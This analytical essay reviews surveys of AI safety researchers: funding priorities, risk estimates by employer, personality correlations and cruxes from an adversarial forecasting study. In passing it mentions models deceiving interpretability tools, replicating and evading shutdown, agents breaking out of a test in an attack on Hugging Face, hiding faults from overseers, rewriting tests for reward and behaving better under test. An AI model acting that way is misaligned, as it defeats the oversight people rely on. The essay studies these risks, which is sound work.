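Respondents most strongly supported work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 (73%) wanted more or much more for it, and its mean rating was +0.78. Work on "better futures", which aims for a good long-term future and not just survival, averaged +0.51. Work on misaligned AI takeover, the danger that most alignment research addresses, averaged −0.14.

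The average for misaligned AI is only slightly negative. The 59 responses add up to about −8 points, so the average would have been zero if about eight people had answered one step higher. Opinion also split by when respondents expected AGI. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer.

The organisers don't report why the groups differed. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 may think alignment needs every available researcher now, while someone who expects it in 2038 may think the present workforce can grow on its own and that neglected risks need the money more. If that explains the difference, the two groups could still agree about how dangerous misaligned AI is, and a funder would need to form a view about AGI dates before drawing conclusions from the average.

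A commenter who also objected to the guest list doubted that all the respondents had answered the same question. The commenter guessed that some took "on the margin" to mean that the field's budget would grow, so they could vote for more of everything and rate the most neglected areas highest. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one risk would mean less for another.

Two respondents with the same opinions would then answer differently. Suppose both think that misaligned AI deserves more money than it gets, but that human takeover is far more neglected. If one expects the budget to grow, she might answer +1 for misaligned AI and +2 for human takeover. If the other assumes a fixed budget, he has to cut something, and misaligned AI is the obvious choice because it is the largest programme. He might answer −1 and +1. Their average for misaligned AI is zero, which looks like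 indifference, although both want more work on it.

At least one respondent's comment fits the commenter's guess. This person thought all the issues deserved much more support than they received, so they answered mainly by which seemed most neglected. A low mark from this respondent therefore means only that a cause seemed less neglected than the others. Other respondents had reasons that the scale could not record. One wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI development, and would have marked it "much more". Another wanted less of the community's money to go to AI-enabled bioterrorism, because national security agencies were likely to deal with it.

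The organisers also asked which sub-fields it was most important to give "significantly more resources", and let people choose up to three of 14. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US. Only 15% of the 58 people who answered, about nine, chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. If everybody had picked three at random, about 21% would have chosen each sub-field.

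This result doesn't show that attendees thought technical research was unimportant. A respondent could believe that it has done more good than any other sub-field and still pick three that have fewer staff. Some may have thought that AI companies would pay for technical safety work anyway, while hardly any company will pay for campaigns to regulate AI. Because respondents chose only three, a sub-field that everyone ranked fourth would receive no votes.

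In written comments, one attendee said the field should recruit experienced people who could found and lead organisations, and complained that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the big AI companies. In the memos that attendees wrote for one another, the organisers found broad agreement that talent limits the field more than funding does. But of the 31 IAPS respondents who favoured anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that the main bottleneck was a lack of *funding for* top talent. If they are right, better pay would bring some researchers into the field. If there are too few suitable people at any salary, though, a larger grant would mostly raise the pay of those already there.

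### How a funder could use the two surveys

| | IAPS, winter 2024–25 | Summit, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on offer | 105 areas of technical research | Broad risks, then 14 sub-fields |
| Extra resources | About $10 million over two years | Not specified |
| Harm in question | More than 100 deaths or $10 billion | Existential risk |
| Who compared the options | Specialists, mostly within their own categories | Attendees, across all the options |
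| What it can't compare | Technical research with policy or advocacy | One kind of technical research with another |

O'Brien and colleagues' IAPS survey found many promising uses for technical grants, while the Summit's respondents mostly wanted extra resources to go elsewhere. These results are compatible because the two surveys' questions hardly overlap. The IAPS list didn't include advocacy, so respondents couldn't say it would do more good than evaluations. The Summit survey grouped evaluations and theory under "technical AI safety research", so respondents couldn't say that evaluations needed money and theory didn't. The same researcher could have given monitoring of AI agents two 5s in 2025 and voted for three kinds of policy work in 2026 without changing her mind.

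A public research agency that may fund only technical work will learn more from the IAPS survey. It could start with areas that many people rated and agreed on, such as monitoring agents or detecting hidden abilities, and consult further before funding an area that only three people rated. A philanthropist who can fund either lobbying or laboratories will learn more from the Summit, and should read it as the advice of one influential circle. Neither survey covers the whole decision. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* doesn't either, because it uses the views of 272 experts to rank how severe the risks are, but not how well anyone could reduce them.

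Answers about where the next money and people should go also become outdated faster than answers about which research is promising. If funders took the Summit's advice and spent heavily on preventing AI-enabled human takeover, the case for another grant there would weaken even if everyone still thought the problem was serious. The IAPS ratings have the same weakness, because O'Brien and colleagues called evaluations undercapitalised in May 2025 and any large grants since then would have reduced the shortfall.

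An organiser could avoid much of this trouble by telling respondents roughly how much each kind of work receives now and asking them to divide an extra $10 million, then an extra $100 million. Fixing the sum would remove the ambiguity between the two readings of "on the margin". Comparing the two answers would show which kinds of work respondents think would soon run out of good projects, and which, like supply-chain security, they think need a large sum to start.

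## Do answers differ by organisation and seniority?

Bensinger ran his 2021 survey partly because he suspected that safety researchers at different organisations disagree a lot, and that a survey's results therefore depend on whom the organiser invites. He published all 44 answers in an anonymised spreadsheet, so anyone can sort them by employer and type of work. The table gives the median answer for each employer, with the lowest and highest answers in brackets.

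| Employer | People | First question: future drastically worse because of too little safety research | Second question: future drastically worse because AI systems don't do what their deployers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% (26–98%) | 70% (66–98%) |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 17.5% (5–25%) | 42.5% (6–50%) |
| CHAI | 2 | 39% (10–68%) | 39% (15–63%) |
| OpenAI | 6 | 12.5% (2–25%) | 26% (2–30%) |
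| FHI | 10 | 10% (8–50%) | 15% (10–56%) |
| None given | 16 | 20% (3–92%) | 35% (3–95%) |

No one named DeepMind. A seventeenth person who named no employer gave ranges instead of single figures, and the table leaves that answer out.

### MIRI and everyone else

All five MIRI respondents gave answers of 66% or higher to the second question, while the highest answer from the 22 respondents at the other named organisations was 63%. If answers were unrelated to employer, the five MIRI answers would be the five highest of the 27 by chance about once in 80,000 times. Even a few answers can therefore show that two groups of respondents differ, if the difference is large enough.

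Five answers are weak evidence of what a whole organisation believes. If you draw five people at random from a large group, the group's median answer lies between their lowest and highest answers about 94% of the time. This is because each person has an even chance of answering above the median, so all five land above it once in 32 draws, and all five land below it equally often. MIRI's five answers to the first question range from 26% to 98%, which rules out very little. With two people, as at CHAI, the range contains the median only half the time.

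Bensinger writes in *Existential risk from AI survey results* that he sent the survey to 17 people at MIRI, though, and these five chose to answer and to name their employer. If the other twelve all put the probability at 20%, the median at MIRI would be 20% and the table would look the same. We know only that at least five of the 17 answered 66% or more.

Without MIRI, answers differ little between employers. Employer accounts for 61% of the variance in answers to the second question when MIRI's five answers are included, but only about 11% of the variance in the other 22. Shuffling those 22 answers at random among groups of the same sizes would produce about 14% on average. FHI's ten respondents alone ranged from 10% to 56%, and the medians for OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and CHAI all fall inside that range. Bensinger, judging from his chart, thought organisations disagreed a fair amount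 even without MIRI.

Respondents who named no employer make the comparison less certain. Of the ten respondents who answered the second question with 66% or more, five worked at MIRI and five left the employer blank. Some of those who left it blank may also have been MIRI staff. Others may have worked at OpenAI or FHI and not wanted to attach such a high number to their employer's name, in which case the table's figures for those organisations are too low. Adding one answer of 92% to OpenAI's six would raise its mean from 21% to 31%.

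### Technical and strategy researchers

Bensinger also asked respondents to tick one box if they had done a lot of technical safety research, and another if they had done a lot of governance or strategy work. Of the 44 respondents, 26 ticked only the first box and ten ticked only the second. The technical researchers were more worried than the governance and strategy researchers.

| Group | People | First question, median | Second question, median |
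|---|---|---|---|
| Technical only | 26 | 22.5% | 35% |
| Technical only, without those who named MIRI | 22 | 20% | 30% |
| Strategy only | 10 | 12% | 16.5% |

MIRI's respondents account for a little of the gap between technical and strategy researchers, because four of the five were in the technical group and none was in the strategy group. The gap also appears within FHI, where the median answer to the second question was 40% among three technical researchers and 13.5% among four strategy researchers.

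The medians exaggerate the difference between technical researchers and strategists. On the second question, the means were closer, at 42% for technical researchers and 32% for strategists, because four of the ten strategists answered 50% or more. A randomly chosen technical researcher would have a higher answer than a randomly chosen strategist about 62% of the time. Even if the two groups had identical views, more than a quarter of surveys with groups of these sizes would show a difference at least this large, so the answers don't establish whether the two kinds of researcher really differ.

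### What became of these organisations

The field has changed since the table's data were collected. Oxford University closed FHI in April 2024. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. MIRI has moved its main effort from technical research to warning policymakers and the public. OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to align superintelligence and disbanded it the following year.

No later survey seems to have published estimates of risk or difficulty by employer. AE Studio asked its respondents where they worked, but its write-up only lists the organisations. DeepMind's poll covers a single employer and is about Yudkowsky's arguments, so nobody can compare its answers with another company's. No published table of estimates by employer includes Anthropic, which has one of the largest safety teams.

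### Leaders and newcomers

Roughly 22 of the 125 respondents (18%) in AE Studio's 2024 sample led organisations. AE Studio found a group of "extremely optimistic" people among these leaders, but it measured optimism as a personality trait by asking how far respondents saw themselves as an optimist or as someone with a "glass-half-full" mentality. Someone optimistic in this sense could still think alignment is nearly hopeless.

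AE Studio suggests that good leaders are motivated by a belief that hard work on important problems will pay off. Two other possible explanations, unrelated to how hard alignment is, are that pessimists rarely start organisations and that leaders get used to sounding confident in front of staff and funders.

The write-up doesn't report whether leaders and other researchers disagreed about the field being on track, or about which agendas are promising. Anyone could check this with the data in *alignment survey dashboard*, but the sample is too small to reveal modest differences. With 22 leaders and 103 others, the share who agree with a statement would have to differ by about 23 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers people at the Summit on Existential Security whom the organisers considered leaders and key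 thinkers, so it has no junior researchers to compare them with.

AE Studio found that stricter inclusion rules made no statistically significant difference to its main results, but this is a weak test of whether newcomers and veterans disagree. About 50 respondents had been involved for two years or more. If 40% of them agreed with a statement and 60% of the 75 newer people did, 52% of the whole sample would agree. Dropping the newcomers would then move the result by only 12 points, although the two groups were 20 points apart.

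The only split with a gap this large is the one described earlier, on pausing or slowing AI development. Support was 55% among researchers who had published on alignment and 75% among the rest. The commenter who found this gap had also checked other questions and said the personality results hardly changed, so the gap was reported partly because it stood out.

He also gave a reason to doubt that the split measures seniority. He had found the survey through AI Safety Camp, a training programme for newcomers, and filled it in largely so that the camp, whose funding was in doubt, would receive the $40 donation. He wasn't sure he counted as an alignment researcher. The camp was the most popular choice of charity, with 37 of the 93 donations. AE Studio replied that only seven of 124 participants had said they were involved with the camp, and that many others may have chosen it because it had publicly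 asked for money. Still, some respondents without publications may have been supporters of the field more than junior members of it.

### Gender, temperament and chance

AE Studio also reports that views on alignment are correlated with gender and personality. Besides the difference over control and coexistence mentioned earlier, women were more likely than men to want the field to be multidisciplinary, and slightly less likely to think that researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics or a similar field. AE Studio concludes that the field should try to recruit more women, partly because their views seem to differ meaningfully from men's.

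These results rest on the answers of about 13 women, and the case for recruiting women doesn't depend on them. If answers typically differ from the average by about one step on the five-step scale, the mean for 13 women would have to differ from the mean for 112 men by nearly 0.6 of a step to be statistically significant. The women and men in the sample may also have differed in other ways that could explain a difference in views, such as field of study or time in alignment.

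AE Studio used standard psychological questionnaires to score each respondent on many personality traits. It then trained a random forest, a program that combines the outputs of many decision trees, to predict people's positions on alignment from these scores. The predictions were significantly better than chance. How much a person valued liberty was the most useful score for predicting their answer to the statement about pausing or slowing AI, and their own self-control was the most useful for predicting how promising they found "controlling the AI".

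AE Studio finds the first of these sensible and the second intriguing. But for every question, some score has to come top, and it is easy to find a plausible explanation afterwards. For example, people with a lot of self-control might value control in general, or people who lack it might appreciate its importance. "Better than chance" also covers a wide range of accuracy. A program that guesses correctly 60% of the time, when tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time, is better than chance but is little help in predicting any one researcher's answers.

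Respondents who preferred money sooner tended to rate theory higher (correlation 0.19, p = 0.03). If the two were unrelated, a random sample of this size would show a correlation at least this strong about 3% of the time. Taken alone, that would be mild evidence of a relationship, although the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.35.

It was not the only relationship AE Studio could have found. Its questionnaires produced at least twelve scores:

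- five for the main personality traits;
- three for moral values;
- four for risk-taking, self-control, attitude to future money and concern for others.

Respondents also rated four groups of research, which makes 48 possible pairs of a score and a rating. Even if no score were related to any rating, an average of 48 × 0.03, or about 1.4, of the pairs would reach a p-value of 0.03 or lower. If the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be 77%. Some traits go together, so the pairs aren't independent, which changes the 77% but not the average of 1.4.

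A simple correction for multiple testing divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 48 tests the threshold falls to about 0.001, and the p-value for theory is about 30 times higher. AE Studio doesn't say how many pairs it examined, and the count of 48 leaves out all the statements about timelines, pauses and the state of the field.

When a reader suggested that the survey should have looked at other kinds of diversity, Berg, who co-wrote the results, replied with a statistically significant difference between researchers in urban or semi-urban areas and those living elsewhere. This difference may be due to chance, since anyone can divide the sample by any question on the form, and about one comparison in twenty will look significant even if the groups don't differ. It is also possible that city life affects how people think about alignment, or attracts people who think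 differently.

AE Studio calls the project exploratory and says that others should repeat it with a narrower focus. A proper test of the result for theory would predict it in advance and then survey new people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.19, an organiser would need about 215 respondents, more than a third of the estimated 600 people in technical AI safety.

### CaML's panel and the forum voters

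CaML's 14 panellists and its forum voters rated the same statements from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Among the voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. The panel's mean rating was +0.4, close to neutral.

The 84% is the share of voters on the "agree" side, however strongly they agreed, whereas the panel's figure is a mean. CaML reports a standard deviation of 2.6, so the panellists' answers typically lay two or three points from that mean. If the 14 were a random sample of experts, the experts' mean could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to +2.

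One panellist thought that deceptive systems would succeed only if developers put strong pressure on them in training or gave them a lot of influence over the training of their successors. With reasonable precautions, the panellist didn't expect interpretability to face much resistance. Another expected an arms race between the tools and the systems. Both answers are conditional, so neither clearly matches an option on an agreement scale. A voter who assumes developers will be careless can agree strongly without contradicting a panellist who assumes they will be careful.

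The two groups also saw different versions of the survey. The panel answered first, and CaML then used its feedback to add clarifications for the public. For example, CaML told voters that "deceptive" meant systems that try to hide features of themselves from humans and operators, and that statements about the future covered roughly the next two years. Without these notes, panellists may have had to consider many kinds of deception over many decades. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from the wording, and CaML would have to give the panel the final version to find out how much.

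The groups disagreed most about s-risks, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The voters leaned against the statement that, at the margin, work on s-risks from AI is more important than work on existential risks (mean −1.2), while the panel leaned in favour (+1.2).

Chance would not usually produce a gap of 2.4 points between groups of these sizes, but the choice of panellists could easily account for it. By one commenter's count, about half of them worked mainly on animals, digital minds or suffering. If those seven had averaged +3.5 and the other seven −1.1, almost the same as the public, the panel's mean would be +1.2. CaML reports a standard deviation of 3.2 for this question, the highest of the set, which is consistent with a panel split in this way. Both groups leaned towards disagreeing that s-risk research is making good progress and is on track. Only three of 73 voters agreed,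 none strongly.

The comparison between panel and public doesn't show that expertise makes people less worried about deceptive AI or more worried about suffering. CaML could separate the effect of expertise from that of selection by asking all respondents, including voters, what they work on and for how long, and comparing people in the same line of work.

Groups can also seem to disagree because they use words differently. In a comment on CaML's June round, Dawn Drescher, one of the panellists, observed that people interested in decision theory and the theory of agents mean something very sophisticated by "AI alignment", while others mean only that the AI acts roughly as a well-intentioned person would. She thought the first kind was good but very hard to achieve, and the second possibly dangerous. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) used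 the phrase "robust alignment", and Tidmarsh, one of the organisers, replied that it was deliberately vague so that people could apply their own view of how hard alignment is. Two organisations whose staff use "alignment" in these two ways would give different answers about difficulty even if they expected the same future.

### Do employers shape views?

MIRI's respondents may have been more pessimistic because working there made them so, because pessimists were more likely to apply, or because people who became less pessimistic left. A single survey can't tell these explanations apart, since all three would produce the results in the table at the start of this section.

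On the second question of Bensinger's survey, the mean answer was 80% among MIRI staff and 28% at the other named organisations. A forum reader guessing the results in advance, in the comments on *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, had expected MIRI staff to be far gloomier than everyone else. People who join MIRI certainly know this reputation too, and someone who thinks the risk is 5% has little reason to apply there.

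One respondent at OpenAI, who had worked in the field for about six years, wrote that their estimates had not moved much in the last two years and wondered whether they should be looking for things that might change them. This is one comment, but it suggests that views may settle early, before a second or third employer has much influence.

To separate the explanations, an organiser would have to survey the same people more than once, ideally starting before they take a job. For example, new recruits to a pessimistic institute might put the risk at 50% when they arrive and 60% two years later, while similar researchers elsewhere go from 20% to 25%. The gap between the groups would have grown from 30 points to 35, so 30 points would have come from who joined and at most five from working there. The organiser would also have to keep surveying people who left. If the recruits who became more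 hopeful left and dropped out of the survey, the institute would appear to have made everyone more pessimistic.

Researchers have done this kind of follow-up interview study with AI researchers in general. *Analyze transcripts*, an analysis of one such series, reports that 51% of participants said five to six months later that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. But they were describing the change from memory. Asking them to estimate the same probabilities both times would show the size and direction of any change.

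Bensinger was well placed to survey the same people again, because he had respondents' names and removed them only before publication, but he described the survey as a one-off. The ten people who named FHI would be especially worth asking again. Most people leave an employer by choice, sometimes because they disagree with it, but FHI's closure forced everybody still there to move, whatever they thought about AI. If their estimates have since moved towards those of their new colleagues, that would be some evidence that employers influence views. The evidence would be stronger if the organiser also knew what they believed just before they chose where to go.

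## What would change their minds?

The surveys described so far record respondents' estimates, such as a 25% chance of catastrophe, but rarely ask what would change those estimates. The DeepMind team came closest when it listed its cruxes, the questions whose answers could change its members' minds, but it didn't estimate how much each answer would change their views.

Two researchers can give the same estimate of risk and have different cruxes. Suppose both put the risk at 25%. One would lower the estimate to 5% if there were a reliable way to detect deception in a model, but would barely change it after an international treaty. The other would lower it to 5% after a treaty, but thinks deception detectors would change little because careless companies wouldn't use them. In a survey that asked only for estimates, they would appear to agree.

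To find a crux, an organiser needs three more numbers from each person: the chance that some event *C* will happen, the risk of catastrophe *U* if it does, and the risk if it doesn't. If the person is consistent, these numbers average out to their present estimate:

P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* given *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* given not *C*)

### An eight-week search for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) made the most thorough attempt to answer this question in April and May 2023, through an adversarial collaboration, a study that people on opposite sides of a dispute carry out together. In a tournament the year before, AI experts had rated extinction from AI much more likely than superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and neither side had persuaded the other. Critics suspected that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other enough.

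FRI recruited 22 people this time. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum, and every two weeks held a call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's views.

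Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the best into 33 forecasting questions that would have answers by 2030. It asked participants to think about each question for about ten minutes, except for four that got about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high the risk would be if it happened, and the organisers calculated the risk if it didn't.

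*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defines existential catastrophe narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI systems permanently rule over billions of people doesn't count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of catastrophe after moving some of its probability to this kind of takeover.

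### How to score a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the risk from the answer. A question about an unlikely event can score low even if the event would greatly change the person's estimate.

A participant with the alias Riley put the risk at 30%. Riley saw a 20% chance that several prominent alignment researchers would become much less worried by 2030. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if that happened and rise to 33.8% if it didn't.

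The scoring uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is zero when somebody is sure of the answer and highest at 50%. For a probability *p* it is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln (1 − *p*). Riley's uncertainty is now 0.611. It would fall to 0.423 if the researchers became less worried and rise to 0.639 if they didn't. Riley gives these outcomes probabilities of 20% and 80%, so the average is 0.596, and Riley expects the answer to remove 2.4% of the present uncertainty. That was the median score for this question in the concerned group, and no other question with an answer by 2030 scored higher.

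The table gives the median answers for five of the leading cruxes. Before considering these events, the median concerned participant put the risk at 25% and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say that their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
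| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| METR or a similar group finds that leading models can replicate by themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

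Each group's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would see a change of view among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence, though some may simply defer to their peers. The answer is sensible, but it leaves open what would change the minds of the five researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah). Detecting a change also requires an earlier estimate to compare with. Nanda gave at least 10% in September 2026, which could be half or double what he would have said in 2023.

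Some popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. In both groups, the median participant would not change their estimate of the risk on hearing that the American economy had grown by 4% a year, that AI systems had written successful apps and academic articles by themselves, or that the US government had begun to require tests before release. Answers to such questions can be hard to interpret because an event can be good in itself and still be a bad sign. A testing law might reduce the risk, but governments might pass it only because AI had become frightening. Most participants seem to have taken such signals into account, so their answers don't show whether they thought the event itself would help.

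### Why the gap barely closed

Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the way governments and the public had responded to AI since the release of GPT-4 as a reason, which they could have observed without talking to the sceptics.

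The question about METR did most to bring the two sides together, and was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In the median pair, though, it would close only about 5% of a gap of 22.7 percentage points, or roughly one point according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, FRI's summary of the project.

Most of that narrowing would come from METR finding no such abilities by the end of 2030, which would lower the median concerned participant's estimate to about 23%. If METR did find them, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%, and sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely. Some concerned participants would worry more after a finding because dangerous AI had arrived sooner than expected, while others would worry less because somebody had caught the problem in time.

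The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which METR helped to investigate, doesn't obviously settle the question. A group of agents that breaks out of a test has shown some of the required skills, but the wording also requires that models can acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the outside world.

Resolving the question about the five researchers would probably drive the two sides further apart. Claire (an alias), Riley's counterpart in the median pair, put the risk at 0.0000001% and would not change that whatever the researchers said. She also saw only a 1% chance that they would become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues combine her forecast with Riley's, which gives about a 5% chance of that happening. The likely outcome is therefore that the researchers stay worried, Riley's estimate of the risk rises to 33.8%, and Claire's does not change.

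The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much they can expect any question to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect a more than 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. And 2030 is early for settling a dispute about 2100. Both groups were almost equally confident that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (88% for the concerned, 90% for the sceptics). But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

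Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap, since each side could summarise most of the other's arguments. But a reader of FRI's summary noticed that the sceptics left out the concerned group's leading argument, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

Another reader thought that an argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. That is a fair worry for alignment researchers, who have a personal stake in their field's importance. But forecasters mostly built their records on questions that resolved within two years, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to questions about 2100.

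It is also normal for beliefs to change little in an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2026 paper, covers 29 scholars who took part in 13 such projects. Asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Everyone in the sample had finished their project, so it leaves out any pairs who gave up in frustration.

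The FRI project had only 22 participants, and its concerned group included both safety researchers and generalists. But it seems to be the only study that has asked a group including alignment researchers to quantify what would change their minds.

### What moves newcomers

Two larger studies of what changes people's minds mostly covered people outside alignment, so they are better evidence about what persuades newcomers than about what would persuade alignment researchers.

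Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 and presented the main arguments for AI risk to them. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work. Gates directly asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything during the conversation, and 24 said they had. The share was probably lower across the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds.

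Some of those who didn't want to work on alignment said they would first need to see examples of the problem in current systems. They said this months before ChatGPT appeared. Researchers have since published many such examples, but nobody seems to have gone back to ask them whether the examples were enough.

Field used 42 of Gates's interviews to find the most common objections to AI safety, and asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements based on them. Experts who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

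That correlation accounts for about 5% of the variation, and it doesn't show that learning the concepts causes worry, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The survey included a small test of this, in which participants read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about AI or other technology and the fourth an ordinary news article. Their views hardly changed, and the four texts had similar effects. The texts may have been too short to matter, since each took less than five minutes to read.

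Even if unfamiliarity explains why many machine learning researchers are unworried, it can't explain disagreement within the safety field. Bensinger's respondents all worked on long-term AI risk, and their answers ranged from 2% to 98%. Field's sample includes too few safety researchers to show much about their views. The percentages reported for each occupation are consistent with 86 respondents, eight of them safety researchers, but the average ratings reported for safety researchers are consistent with seven.

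A public debate seems to have changed newcomers' views more than Field's texts did. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the survey of a Harvard audience, 60% of people with little previous knowledge raised their estimate of the risk after the debate, and none lowered it. Self-described experts were the only group in which everyone who changed their estimate lowered it. The second survey came right after the debate, so the changes may not have lasted.

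### Researchers who moved, and their reasons

A few alignment researchers have explained in public why they became more optimistic. In December 2025 Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at FAR AI and Redwood Research, left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on keeping AI under control. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports two main reasons. He thinks language models gain a fairly good understanding of human values from the vast amount of human writing they learn from. He also thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because new models cost too much, improve too slowly during training, and have so far followed one another too smoothly for any one of them to suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

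In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He finds current models better aligned than he had expected, which makes him hopeful about using AI systems to supervise stronger ones.

To move that far on evidence alone, he would need to have seen things about twelve times as likely in a world that avoids extinction as in one that doesn't. Of the events in the FRI table, only a widely accepted solution to alignment would have moved the median concerned participant by more than that.

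Other researchers accept much of this evidence but draw a weaker conclusion. Jan Leike of Anthropic agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step, but says they are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger also thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has yet had to do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that a lot would break down once models were far beyond human ability. He has also written that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and could fall to 7% with political will and serious investment.

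These researchers therefore disagree less about how today's models behave than about whether we can infer much from that behaviour about stronger models. Another year of well-behaved assistants might reassure Garriga-Alonso further without changing Hubinger's mind.

Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple gave their reasons before the attack on Hugging Face and may have changed their minds since. Optimists and pessimists can both cite the attack as evidence for their views.

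Researchers sounded more alarmed in September 2026, but it is hard to tell how many had changed their minds. Hubinger, Nanda and Geoffrey Irving gave the high estimates described earlier that month, but we would need an earlier estimate from each of them to know whether their views had changed. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows how worried he was by then, but not when he became worried.

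Reports of individual researchers changing their minds can't replace a survey, because researchers who give the same estimate as last year aren't news. Suppose that in one year 30 of the field's 600 technical researchers become much more hopeful, 30 become much more worried, and 540 hardly change their views. A journalist could write a truthful article about four of the hopeful ones, and after a bad incident another could write a truthful article about four of the worried ones. Readers would think the field had become more hopeful and then more worried, though its average view hadn't changed.

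The earlier case involved hopeful people leaving a single employer, but they can also leave the field. Garriga-Alonso quit because he had become optimistic, so a survey of people currently employed in alignment would miss him.

### Two questions a survey could ask

A future survey could base its crux questions on the points that divide Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple from Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt. The first might concern oversight:

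*By the end of 2028, will an independent group report a method that lets people, helped by weaker AI systems, catch at least 90% of the faults hidden in work that those people could not have done themselves?*

Some of the faults should come from models that researchers have trained to conceal them, since a fault that a tester plants may be easier to find than one that a capable system hides. The group should also repeat the test with increasingly capable models. If the overseers caught 95%, 94% and 93% of the faults as the models improved, that would be evidence that oversight keeps up with capability. Results of 95%, 80% and 50% would support Greenblatt's expectation that oversight breaks down.

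Two imaginary respondents show what an organiser could learn before anyone runs the test.

| | Present estimate of the risk | Chance of "yes" | Estimate after "yes" | Estimate after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 6% | 70% | 4% | 10.7% |
| Pessimist | 30% | 20% | 10% | 35% |

A "yes" on oversight would shrink the gap between the two hypothetical respondents' estimates from 24 points to 6. A "no" would leave it at about 24, although both would be more worried. If most real respondents gave almost the same estimate after either answer, oversight would not be a crux for them, however often they mention it in interviews.

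The other question might test whether developers really learn from failure:

*Take ten kinds of misbehaviour that developers had found and treated by the end of 2026, such as rewriting tests to get a reward. In how many will the strongest models of 2028 misbehave no more often than the treated models did, on new tasks written by outsiders?*

If eight or more of the ten faults stayed fixed, that would support Garriga-Alonso's view that developers can fix problems as they go. If five or more came back, that would suggest that remedies wear off as models grow. The outsiders should also count incidents in ordinary use, in case the models behave better under test. Somebody who shares Hubinger's fear of hidden deception might hardly change their mind after either result, since people managed to notice all ten faults. That would mean the optimists' best evidence doesn't address his main worry.

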